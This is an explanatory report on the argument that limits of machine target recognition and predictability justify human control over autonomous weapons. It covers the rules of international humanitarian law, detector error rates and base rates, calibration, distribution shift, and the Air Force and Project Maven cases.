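# Limits of machine target recognition and predictability as a reason for human control over weapons

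## What is the argument, and which rules of war does it rest on?

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Landmines and some ship-defence guns already work this way, and armed forces are now extending the method to more kinds of target and to busier surroundings. Many governments, lawyers and engineers hold that people must keep control over these weapons. One of their main arguments is that machines cannot yet recognise targets reliably enough in war, and that nobody can predict well enough where the machines will fail.

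Suppose an army learns that enemy soldiers travel to the front in ordinary utility trucks. It launches a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until its sensors detect a target, and sets it to attack trucks of that shape on a certain road. An hour later, the sensors register a truck with a matching outline, engine heat and speed. The truck may be carrying soldiers or a family fleeing the fighting. Nobody on the attacking side has picked out this truck, and whether the munition strikes it depends on a comparison made by software.

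In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate is to uphold the law of war, uses the two kinds of truck as an example of a high risk of error. Its contrasting example is a weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of enemy submarine, because a merchant ship is less likely to set it off.

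### The weapons

The army loaded the munition with a target profile, a generalised pattern that triggers a strike when the sensors detect a match. A profile may consist of shape, heat, movement, weight, sound or a radar signal. Because it describes only a kind of thing, the users of an autonomous weapon system do not choose the specific person or object that sets off a strike, as the ICRC points out. They will probably not know which person or object it will be, or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

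The US Department of Defense uses much the same definition and counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can watch and override it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the "standard" view and show that it covers missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar emissions, and even landmines. A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to qualify. In September 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed by consensus on its own characterisation of *lethal* systems, which covers combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life and without an operator's intervention. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, rates the wording a mixed success. The wording does not settle in advance which parts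 belong to the weapon in a network where one sensor finds a possible target, another confirms it and a third node fires.

The best-known working example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy put into service in 1980 and more than twenty other states have since adopted. It searches for and detects incoming missiles and aircraft, evaluates the threat, tracks it, fires and checks the result, with no operator input during the engagement. According to the ICRC, militaries currently use autonomous weapons generally against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out, and almost always with an operator who can step in. Mines are the main exception. The argument about recognition therefore mostly concerns the move towards using these weapons against trucks, buildings and people.

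With a decision support system, the software would have marked the truck on a screen as a proposed target, and an officer would then have decided whether to fire. The same recognition error can occur in both arrangements, but with decision support it leads to an attack only if a person decides to fire. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study in international law, Sari (2026) adds that even an autonomous weapon does only part of the targeting. People choose the category of target and build the profile beforehand, and the weapon searches for an object that matches it. A missile that flies to a specific truck an operator has already picked is not autonomous in this sense, even if its steering is highly advanced.

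### The rules

The relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC also considers them customary law, which binds states through general practice whether or not they have joined the treaty.

The basic rule is distinction, which requires a party to a conflict to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Applying it takes more than identifying someone as a civilian or a soldier, because a person's protection can change. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers gain protection when they are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through wounds, sickness, capture or surrender.

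Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A warship or a military radar is a military objective by nature, and its status varies little. A hill, a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross and a hotel that houses troops for a week are military objectives only because of the situation. The same is true of the utility truck, which is a military objective by use while it carries soldiers to the front. Once the soldiers have got out and the owner has it back, it is a civilian object again, although its shape and engine heat have not changed.

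Article 51 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one, or uses a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC applies this definition to target profiles. In its view, a commander who activates a weapon against enemy troop carriers launches an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area can reasonably be expected to trigger it, or if the commander has no idea what else might trigger it.

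Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and Article 52 sets up a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes. Neither article specifies a percentage. According to the ICRC, an attacker in doubt must assess whether the indicators are enough to warrant an attack under the conditions of the moment, and no numerical value in a target profile can replace that assessment.

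To put distinction into practice, Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to ..." that the target is a military objective and that no other rule protects it. Feasible means practicable in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations, so the duty does not demand certainty. Sari divides it into four parts. In the truck example, someone has to gather information about the truck, judge how reliable that information is, decide whether the truck is legally a military objective, and identify this truck as the one the finding concerns.

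Lawyers disagree about when all this must happen. The ICRC holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, because that is the last moment at which a human assessment is certain to be possible. The user must then be satisfied about every strike that might follow, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and period, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The officer who launches the munition must therefore know enough about all the trucks that may use the road. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the actual object under attack and lasts until somebody or something has identified that object, so nobody can fully discharge it at activation. On this view, part of the verification remains to be done when the truck arrives, and by then the task of finding and identifying it has passed to the machine.

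An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality, in Articles 51 and 57, prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. To apply the rule to the truck, the attacker has to know who will be near it when the munition hits and how much military advantage destroying it would bring that day. Sari notes that this weighing has to come after verification of the target, because the rule applies only to attacks on military objectives.

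Article 57 also requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, choose weapons and methods that keep harm to them low, and give effective warning where circumstances permit. Attackers must call off or interrupt an attack once they can see that the target is civilian or protected, or that the harm would be excessive. The ICRC concludes that the law may require an attacker to use a slower weapon where this would let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce the harm to civilians.

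All of these duties fall on people. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) recorded provisional agreement on this point in its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft since replaced by the group's report of September 2026. Strictly, then, the law requires a commander to have good grounds for believing that whatever the machine strikes will be something the commander could lawfully have attacked, but it does not require the machine to understand distinction.

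### The argument in five premises

Different advocates stress different parts of the argument. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Lawful force requires certain facts to be recognised: what or who the target is, whether it has protection at that moment, and which civilians the strike would harm.
2. Machines cannot recognise these facts reliably in the conditions of war.
3. Nobody can foresee the machines' failures well enough to plan around them.
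4. People can supply what is missing.
5. No other safeguard supplies it as well.

Therefore human judgement is needed in targeting.

The first premise is a legal claim, which someone could accept even if they thought machines were very capable. The second and third are separate claims about engineering. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) defines reliability as a measure of how often a system fails, and predictability as a measure of how it will perform in a particular circumstance. Two weapons might each misidentify one vehicle in a hundred, with one making all its mistakes in fog and the other making them in no known pattern. They are equally reliable, but a commander who knows about the first weapon's problem can avoid its mistakes by not using it in fog, and has no similar way to plan around the second's.

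The argument needs the fourth premise to get from a machine's flaws to human control. When a weapon confuses two trucks, that is a reason to involve a person only if the person would tell them apart, or would at least hold fire when unsure. The argument needs the fifth premise because an army could instead test the weapon more rigorously, fit it with a device that shuts it down after an hour, or improve the software until the second premise is no longer true.

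The argument concludes that weapons need human judgement and control, but these can take different forms. Human judgement is the assessment people make in determining what a weapon does, and human control is all the limits, decisions and interventions they use to determine it. An officer who looks at each truck before it is hit exercises both, and so does an officer who never sees a target but restricts the weapon to warships, on a stretch of open sea, for one hour. States have settled on language that covers both cases. The expert group's draft of December 2025 calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", on the grounds that the use and effects of the weapons must comply with international law. The means it lists include limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.

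### Where the argument came from

States have discussed autonomous weapons every year since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The talks began as informal meetings of experts and became a formal expert group in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In November 2026, states gave the group two more years to draft an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

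The best-known short statement of the technical argument is in the ICRC's working paper of August 2019. The ICRC had brought together independent experts in autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics in June 2018. It found that industry standards for civilian machines such as industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for human supervision, predictability and limits on operation, and it saw no reason to require less in war.

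The ICRC wrote that "machines do not see like humans". Image recognition relies on deep neural networks, which learn patterns from large numbers of examples. The ICRC held that these networks do not understand meaning or context and so make mistakes that a human never would. It added that the user often cannot find out how such a system reached its output, that the system may be biased, and that an enemy can trick it. These points support the second and third premises. The ICRC doubted that autonomous weapon systems could comply with the law except in the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments.

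The working paper treats the fourth premise more cautiously than some later uses of the paper do. A supervisor can control an autonomous system only with an adequate understanding of the situation, enough time to intervene and a working means of doing so. Even then, the ICRC warned, supervision is "not a panacea", partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The ICRC had the same concern about decision support systems, even though a person makes the final decision when using them.

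### Dignity and accountability

Two other objections to autonomous weapons are often made alongside this one, and both would still apply to a perfect machine. If a munition never confused the trucks, recognised every surrender and weighed civilian harm as well as the best commander, the argument from recognition would fail against it, because the argument's second premise would be false.

The objection from dignity would stand even if the weapon were flawless. Its supporters hold that letting a machine decide to kill someone wrongs that person, even if they are a lawful target. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which came out of a 2017 meeting of experts, separates such concerns from doubts about technical capacity and describes the enduring ethical arguments as those that "transcend technology". The objection from accountability depends partly on technical capacity,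 because part of the worry is about who answers for mistakes, and a flawless weapon would make none. But the ICRC ties responsibility to the decision to use force, which it regards as a human burden that nobody can pass to an algorithm, and someone has to answer even for a killing that was correct in every respect. The expert group's draft of December 2025 also separates accountability from control, placing judgement and control under compliance with the law and accountability in its own section.

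The objections overlap on predictability. In the argument from recognition, an unpredictable weapon is dangerous because it may hit people by mistake. The ICRC also gives predictability an ethical role, as a link between what the user intended and what the weapon does. On that view, a user who cannot foresee the strike has lost some of the agency that the decision requires, even if the strike hits a soldier.

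The same ICRC report also sets out the main ethical case for autonomous weapons, which is that greater precision and reliability might lead to better respect for the law and fewer humanitarian harms. Anyone who opposes the weapons because they misidentify targets has to take this case seriously, since both arguments concern the number of people wrongly killed. Someone who opposes them on grounds of dignity can accept that they would reduce that number and still object.

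## How does a weapon recognise a target, and what does its error rate mean?

The number of people a weapon kills by mistake depends on how often its software mistakes a non-target for a target, and on how many non-targets are in view. In *Target Profiles* (2019), Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of new weapons, divides a weapon's operation into three stages: sensing, analysis and force. When the sensor is a camera, the analysis takes several steps.

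### From sensor to strike

The camera on a munition circling over a road records the scene many times a second, and each image is a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. From high up, a truck may be only 20 or 30 pixels across.

A program called a detector draws a box around each possible object in an image and gives the box a score between 0 and 1 for every class on its list, perhaps 0.83 for "truck" and 0.10 for "bus". The software then drops every box whose best score is below a set value, called the confidence threshold. It would keep the truck's box at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.9 it would drop the box and report no object there.

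Next, tracking software links the boxes in successive images that seem to show the same vehicle. It can lose a truck behind trees or between two images, and then follow a different vehicle. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) presents a test for such conditions, made from 18,421 frames of drone footage collected from Telegram, X and YouTube.

Tracking also lets designers add an easy check by requiring the score to stay above the threshold for several images before the munition may strike. If errors in separate images were independent, a 2% chance of mistaking a civilian truck for a military one would fall to 8 in a million over three images. In practice, the errors are far from independent. Glare may spoil a single image, but a civilian truck of the same model as the army's looks like a military truck in every image.

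If the truck also meets the other conditions in the profile, such as heat, speed and position, the munition strikes. By then the software has detected the truck (found that something is there) and classified it as a kind of vehicle. It has not identified the truck, which would mean establishing which truck it is or who it belongs to. Whether striking an ordinary utility truck is lawful depends on facts like these.

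### Signatures and learned recognition

Many weapons skip most of these steps because their designers wrote the target profile by hand. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) counted at least 154 military systems with some autonomy in targeting, 49 of which could attack without an operator's direct involvement. The recognition software dates from the 1970s and checks whether a sensor reading matches a known signature in a stored library. It typically uses simple criteria: shape and height for a tank, speed or radio emissions for a missile, and sound for a submarine. Robotic sentry guns were the only weapons in the survey that used such software to find people, and they could establish only that the target was human.

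A landmine has the simplest profile. In Moyes's examples, an anti-personnel mine goes off under anything that presses on it with more than 10 kg, and an anti-vehicle mine under anything above 150 kg. Such a simple rule lets a commander work out what will set the weapon off, including cows and tractors. But the mine can measure only pressure, so pressure has to serve as a proxy for "enemy".

How well a stand-in works depends on how closely the measured property follows military use. A close-in gun such as the Phalanx reacts to the speed and course of an incoming object, and a radar-homing missile reacts to the pulses of a particular kind of radar. Few civilian things fly like an anti-ship missile or transmit like an air-defence radar, so these profiles rarely match civilian objects. Utility trucks have no such distinguishing property, because the army's trucks weigh the same as farmers' trucks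 and run equally hot. A designer can narrow the profile, but Moyes points out that a very narrow profile may fail to match real targets, while a crude one is more likely to match other things.

A camera image holds much more information than a weight or a radar pulse, but nobody can write down a rule for which combinations of pixels make a truck, so developers use learned recognition. They show a neural network many thousands of images in which people have marked and named the objects, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. *LEVIRDet* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained this way on 2.56 million marked objects in satellite and aerial images. The 159 categories include 45 types of aircraft, 71 types of ship and 13 types of vehicle, far more than a designer could separate with rules about height and heat.

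Learned recognition can also be more accurate than traditional methods. *FSGNet* (2026) compares ways to find small targets in infrared images and reports that learned detectors produced significantly fewer false alarms than traditional ones in most scenes. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that machine learning in targeting software was still confined to experimental research. By 2026, Rheinmetall, Hensoldt, Kongsberg and other European defence companies were taking part in tests of learned detectors on military footage.

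The drawback is that people can no longer read the profile, which is the opacity the ICRC warned of. Moyes adds that the things a learned detector wrongly reports may look nothing like a target to a person. The features that trigger it may not even belong to the target. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on radar images with the vehicle blanked out, and it still picked the right one of ten vehicle types 73.3% of the time from the surrounding ground alone.

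Neither method can represent a fact that has no effect on the sensor data. Yang and colleagues allowed for this limit in their labels. Where an image was too poor to show an object's exact type, the people labelling it used a broader category. A canvas-covered truck produces the same pixels whether it carries soldiers or furniture, so no amount of training on those pixels will enable a system to tell the two apart.

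### Misses and false alarms

A detector can make two kinds of error. It can miss a real target, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting a target that isn't there. Engineers measure its performance by recall, the share of real targets it finds, and precision, the share of its reports that are correct. According to *YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025), military specialists call recall "probability of detection" and precision "probability of target declaration".

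A third figure, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-targets that the system wrongly reports as targets. It is easy to confuse with the share of reports that are wrong, especially since people use "false-alarm rate" for both. If a weapon wrongly reports 2% of civilian vehicles as targets, the share of its reports that are wrong could be 2% or 70%, depending on how many civilian vehicles there are.

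The confidence threshold sets the balance between the two kinds of error. If a detector gives three military trucks scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60, and two civilian trucks scores of 0.70 and 0.30, a threshold of 0.5 selects all three military trucks and one civilian truck. Raising the threshold to 0.8 excludes that civilian truck but misses one military truck. No threshold classifies all five correctly, because one civilian truck scored higher than one military truck, and only a better detector or sensor could fix that.

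Setting the threshold therefore means judging how many missed targets to accept in order to avoid wrongly striking one vehicle. For a gun that defends a ship against missiles, a single miss may sink the ship, which is a reason to set a low threshold. A munition designed to attack trucks can let a doubtful one go, because a miss usually means only a lost opportunity. Somebody sets the threshold long before the attack, and the officer who launches the weapon may never learn what it was.

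### Ten thousand vehicles

Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass through an area while a weapon is active, and 100 of them are military. The weapon recognises 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the rest as military.

The weapon flags 95 of the 100 military vehicles and 2% of the 9,900 civilian ones, which is 198. Of the 293 vehicles flagged, 95 are military, so its precision is about 32%. If the weapon struck every vehicle it flagged without human review, about two in three strikes would hit a civilian vehicle.

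A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this system as 98% accurate, because it classifies 9,797 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, but a system that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

If the same weapon, with the same software, is moved to a place where 5,000 of the 10,000 vehicles are military, it finds 4,750 of them and wrongly flags 100 of the 5,000 civilian vehicles, so its precision is about 98%. Only the base rate, the share of all objects in view that really are targets, has changed.

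Alternatively, the weapon could stay where it was with a higher threshold, so that it finds only 70% of military vehicles but wrongly flags only 0.1% of civilian ones. It then flags 70 real targets and about 10 false ones, which raises precision to about 88%, but it misses 30 military vehicles instead of 5.

| Case | Military vehicles among 10,000 | Found | Missed | Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | Precision |
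|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 100 | 95 | 5 | 198 | 32% |
| Half the vehicles military | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 100 | 98% |
| Stricter threshold | 100 | 70 | 30 | about 10 | 88% |

The general rule is easiest to state in odds. Divide the share of targets found by the share of non-targets wrongly flagged, and multiply the result by the odds that a vehicle was military in the first place:

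odds that a flagged vehicle is military = odds before the flag × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

In the original setting the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.02, or 47.5. That is strong evidence, but the odds before the flag were 1 to 99, so afterwards they are 47.5 to 99, which is again a probability of 32%. With the stricter threshold the ratio is 700. Reducing false positives would improve the original system's precision more than finding the military vehicles it misses. If it found every military vehicle instead of 95%, its precision would rise only from 32% to 34%, while halving the false-positive rate to 1% would raise it to 49%. At the original setting, most reports will be wrong wherever fewer than about 2% of the vehicles are military.

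Judging a detector by its 95% while ignoring the base rate is a well-known mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard medical example. If 1% of women have breast cancer, and a scan detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of those with one positive scan have cancer. In computer security, Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that the fallacy undermined intrusion-detection systems, which search for a few attacks among much harmless activity. Erbacher, of the US Army Research Laboratory, found that people in the field still did not clearly understand how low a false-alarm rate needs to be (*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, 2022).

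This arithmetic largely explains why the same weapon can be acceptable at sea but not in a town. If three merchant ships are passing through open water where an enemy squadron is operating, a 2% false-positive rate gives a 6% chance of flagging at least one of them. In the town, the same rate results in 198 flagged civilian vehicles. On the ICRC's reading of the law, a commander who could reasonably expect that result would be launching an indiscriminate attack. The risk depends on how much civilian traffic is present, so it would be higher in a busy shipping lane and lower on a desert road that only the army uses. Moyes makes the same point about a weapon that strikes only once, whose chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are in the area.

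The example assumes that the base rate is known and steady, but a road that carries mostly army traffic at dawn may be full of fleeing families by noon. It also assumes that every civilian vehicle has the same 2% chance of being flagged. Real errors would fall mostly on vehicles that resemble the target, so a civilian truck like the army's would have a much higher than 2% chance of being flagged, and a small hatchback a lower one.

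### What a confidence score means

A weapon's software could in principle report a confidence score for each vehicle it identifies, and the user could allow strikes only when the score is very high. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the system is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) defines a calibrated detector as one whose predictions with a score of 0.8, for example, are correct about 80% of the time.

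*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that the confidence scores of neural-network detectors are miscalibrated even on the kind of images they trained on. Engineers can correct the scores afterwards by comparing them with results on a set of test images. But a missed object has no score to correct, so good calibration does not guarantee any particular rate of misses, as *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) notes about fire alarms.

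Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose engineers calibrate a detector on images in which half the vehicles are military, so that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the vehicle is military. The odds are even before the score and 4 to 1 after it, so the score multiplies the odds by four. On the road where 1 vehicle in 100 is military, the same score turns odds of 1 to 99 into 4 to 99, or a chance of about 4%, although the display still shows 0.8.

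### How well current detectors do

Most published results use a measure called average precision (AP). To calculate it, researchers lower the threshold, record the precision at each level of recall, and average the results. They then usually take the mean over all classes, written mAP. Under AP50, a report counts as correct if the area its box shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. A stricter version, AP50-95, averages AP over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%. An AP50 of 81 therefore does not mean that the detector finds 81% of the objects, or that 81% of its reports are right.

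Detectors score well on ordinary aerial images. *RiO-DETRv2* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a fast detector on DOTA-1.0, a standard collection of 2,806 aerial images with 15 classes of object. The largest version scored about 81 overall on AP50 and 54 on the stricter measure. Its AP50 scores were 89 for ships, 85 for large vehicles and 81 for small vehicles. Detectors do much worse on small objects. On AI-TOD-R, a collection in which the average object is about 11 pixels across, the same version scored 59 on AP50.

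Yang and colleagues' detector gives the best evidence that learned detectors can score highly on image collections they were not trained on. Without retraining, it averaged 80.6 on nine outside benchmarks covering aircraft, ships, vehicles and other objects, and beat rival detectors that had trained on each benchmark's own images.

An average score can hide classes that a detector recognises poorly. *UAVD-Mamba* (2025) lists a mean score of 75.3 for YOLOv11, a widely used detector, on the DroneVehicle collection of drone images. It scored 96.4 for cars and 95.0 for buses, but 74.4 for trucks, 56.3 for vans and 54.2 for freight cars. A munition designed to target trucks would therefore depend on one of the weaker classes. Detectors also seem to have more trouble with fine distinctions. *RiO-DETR* (2026) reports that an earlier version of Hu and colleagues' detector had an AP50 of 77.4 on DIOR-R,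 which has 20 broad classes, and 47.4 on FAIR-1M-2.0, which uses more specific types. The two collections differ in other ways, so the finer classes may not explain the whole gap.

Results on military vehicles vary far more, mainly because researchers set different tasks. Shaya's network named the right vehicle in 99.1% of radar images from MSTAR, a collection covering ten military vehicle types, and in 90.8% of images from a newer collection covering 40 civilian types. Every image contains one of the types the network has to choose from, so the tests do not measure how often it would report a vehicle on empty ground.

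At the other extreme, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of detector on new footage of people and vehicles at military sites in France and Norway. The best scored 29.3 on AP50, and none reached 10 on the stricter measure for small objects seen from the air. These numbers understate what an army could achieve, because none of the detectors had been trained on military images and some lost marks for drawing a box around a tank without its gun barrel. But the test was too easy in another respect, because it merged military and civilian vehicles into a single class and so didn't measure whether a detector could tell a tank from a family car.

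Two smaller studies fall in between. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose image model on 289 pictures of vehicles cropped from three videos of the war in Ukraine. With no extra training, the model named the type of vehicle correctly in 81%, 45% and 88% of cases, depending on video quality. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) trained a small detector on drone images of tanks, artillery, soldiers and other military classes, with filters imitating night vision, thermal cameras and fog. Its AP50 ranged from 60 to 70. Its precision was between 62% and 75% and its recall between 56% and 67%, so at least a quarter of its detections were wrong and it missed at least a third of the objects.

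Few studies report results at the threshold a weapon would use. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) points out that average precision covers a range of thresholds, while anyone who deploys a detector has to pick one. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites Oksuz and colleagues' argument that researchers should judge a deployed detector at the threshold it uses. Hu and colleagues ask their field to publish results at that threshold alongside the usual figures. Yang and colleagues did so in part, comparing their detector with some of its rivals at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

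Even at a fixed threshold, a detector's precision applies only to the mix of objects in the test. Safdar and colleagues trained a detector on US Army infrared footage of a tank, an armoured vehicle, a pickup and an SUV, and its mAP and precision were both 99.6%. They used the same number of images of each vehicle, so half the vehicles in the test were military. Suppose a detector with that precision finds 99% of military vehicles, and all its false reports are of civilian vehicles. It would wrongly flag about 0.4% of civilian vehicles. On a road where 100 of 10,000 vehicles are military, it would make 99 correct reports and about 39 false ones, a precision of about 72%. This assumes that the detector performs as well on the road as in the test, but the mAP of Safdar and colleagues' detector fell to 37.7% when the vehicles were 3 km away instead of at most 2.5 km.

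## Why does recognition get worse outside the test range?

Safdar and colleagues' detector lost most of its score at 3 km, even though the software and vehicle types were the same and only the images looked different. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those in which it is used. It is common in war because armies fight in unfamiliar places and in all weathers, against opponents who are trying to hide.

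### What a network learns from its images

Suppose a developer trains a network on photographs to tell army trucks from civilian ones. Most of the army trucks are on muddy tracks at a base, and most of the civilian trucks are on tarmac. During training, any feature that separates the two groups helps reduce the network's errors. If mud separates them more easily than the shape of the bumper does, the network comes to rely on mud.

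The developer then tests the network on photographs held back from the same collection. It scores very well because the army trucks in those photographs are standing in mud too. The mistake becomes apparent only when a munition flies over farmland after rain, where civilian trucks are also on muddy tracks. Shaya's network had similarly learned from the background, and could often identify a vehicle from the surrounding ground alone.

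Recognition also gets worse when the viewing angle changes. A tank seen from the side shows its tracks and gun, but from directly above it looks like a rectangle with a line across it, and a network trained only on side views may not recognize it. A new camera, a different season or battle damage can also change the image enough to cause errors. Objects missing from the network's list of classes are another source of error. If the list contains only tanks, trucks and cars, a combine harvester may well get its highest score as a tank.

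The effect of bad weather is harder to interpret because it can lower accuracy in two ways at once. Fog may hide a truck's outline completely, in which case more training on foggy pictures will help little and the army needs another sensor. Or the outline may still be visible but look unfamiliar, and then more training can recover much of the lost accuracy. Testers cannot tell from a poor result in snow alone which problem caused it.

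### Why the confidence score may stay high

A network's confidence score mostly reflects which side of a learned boundary an image falls on and how far from that boundary it lies. It does not measure how much the image resembles anything in the training set, so it may not warn the user that something has changed. Suppose a network has learned that a long straight line sticking out of a vehicle means artillery, and that a longer line makes artillery more likely. A truck carrying a telegraph pole could then score higher as artillery than any real gun in the training images.

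Calibration does not reliably keep confidence scores trustworthy outside the test range, because engineers calibrate them on test images that resemble the training images. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) gave networks increasingly distorted images, and the scores became less trustworthy as the distortion grew, even after calibration. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks gave the most reliable scores, but these got worse too.

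Another approach is to have the software flag unfamiliar images so that the weapon can hold fire. The simplest method treats a low top score as the warning. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2017) showed that this works much better than chance, because unfamiliar images tend to get lower scores. It would still miss the truck with the telegraph pole. Other methods try to estimate directly how typical an image is of the training set, but they can also fail. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models then assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the training photographs.

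Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not catch mistakes about familiar ones, such as a farmer's truck of the same model as the army's. Many real targets in a war also look unfamiliar because they are burnt, covered in netting or half hidden behind a wall, and a strict setting would stop the munition from firing at many of them. That protects civilians, but it also gives the army a reason to loosen the setting.

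### The Air Force program that was "confidently wrong"

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target recognition program that had performed well when conditions were perfect. Its first data came from a sensor searching at a slant for one surface-to-surface missile. The second set came from a different sensor searching for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90%. Defense One reported the talk in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

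If the system's confidence score was typically 90%, a confidence threshold would have been almost useless, because one set at 80% would have let through most of the wrong answers along with the right ones. Simpson found the misplaced confidence more worrying than the low accuracy and blamed the training data for both.

Later writers have treated these figures as more exact than they are. Simpson was giving a rough estimate in a talk, and the report does not identify the program or give the number of images or the program's accuracy before the change. The 25% could be either the share of missiles the program found or the share of its detections that were correct. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the case cannot show which change lowered the accuracy. Simpson was describing a test, although a 2026 article carried by Air Force Times places the result "in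 real conditions". The Air Force does not appear to have published any later results for the program.

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, gave Defense One a plausible explanation: systems become brittle when they train on too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Makers of self-driving cars can film more streets, but armies have far fewer pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from other angles than from overhead. Developers therefore increasingly add artificial images generated from real ones.

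### Project Maven

The other well-known case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Its detections now feed the Maven Smart System, a platform that displays possible targets on a map and helps staff match them with weapons. Maven is a decision support system, but it faces the same recognition problem as an autonomous weapon.

In 2024, Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson published the figures that people usually quote. As Air Force Times summarises them, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Other accounts give 30% in snow. Some accounts describe the task as identifying a tank, whereas *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* refers to objects in general and to analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

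None of these accounts gives the number of images or how long the analysts had to look at them. They also do not report how well the analysts did in snow, so the drop to 30% does not show a weakness specific to machines. Manson later told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for people. The gap between 60% and 84%, which also leaves out false alarms, is therefore weak evidence about how machines and people compare in general.

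Manson's 2026 book on the project, along with interviews and reviews, describes how the software responded to new surroundings. The developers started with models that could recognise wedding cake tiers and bridal veils, Manson said in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), and adapted them for drone footage. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of the software's detections were wrong in Somalia, where US forces first tried it in 2017. The software also checked each video image separately, so its markings flickered on and off and distracted the operators, according to Manson's account in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026).

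The software had improved with use, but its recognition got worse when the military moved it to new places. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book, reports that models that had succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people were walking in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine in early 2022, detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%. The models had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks. They also could not distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so an army relying on them might attack a destroyed tank again.

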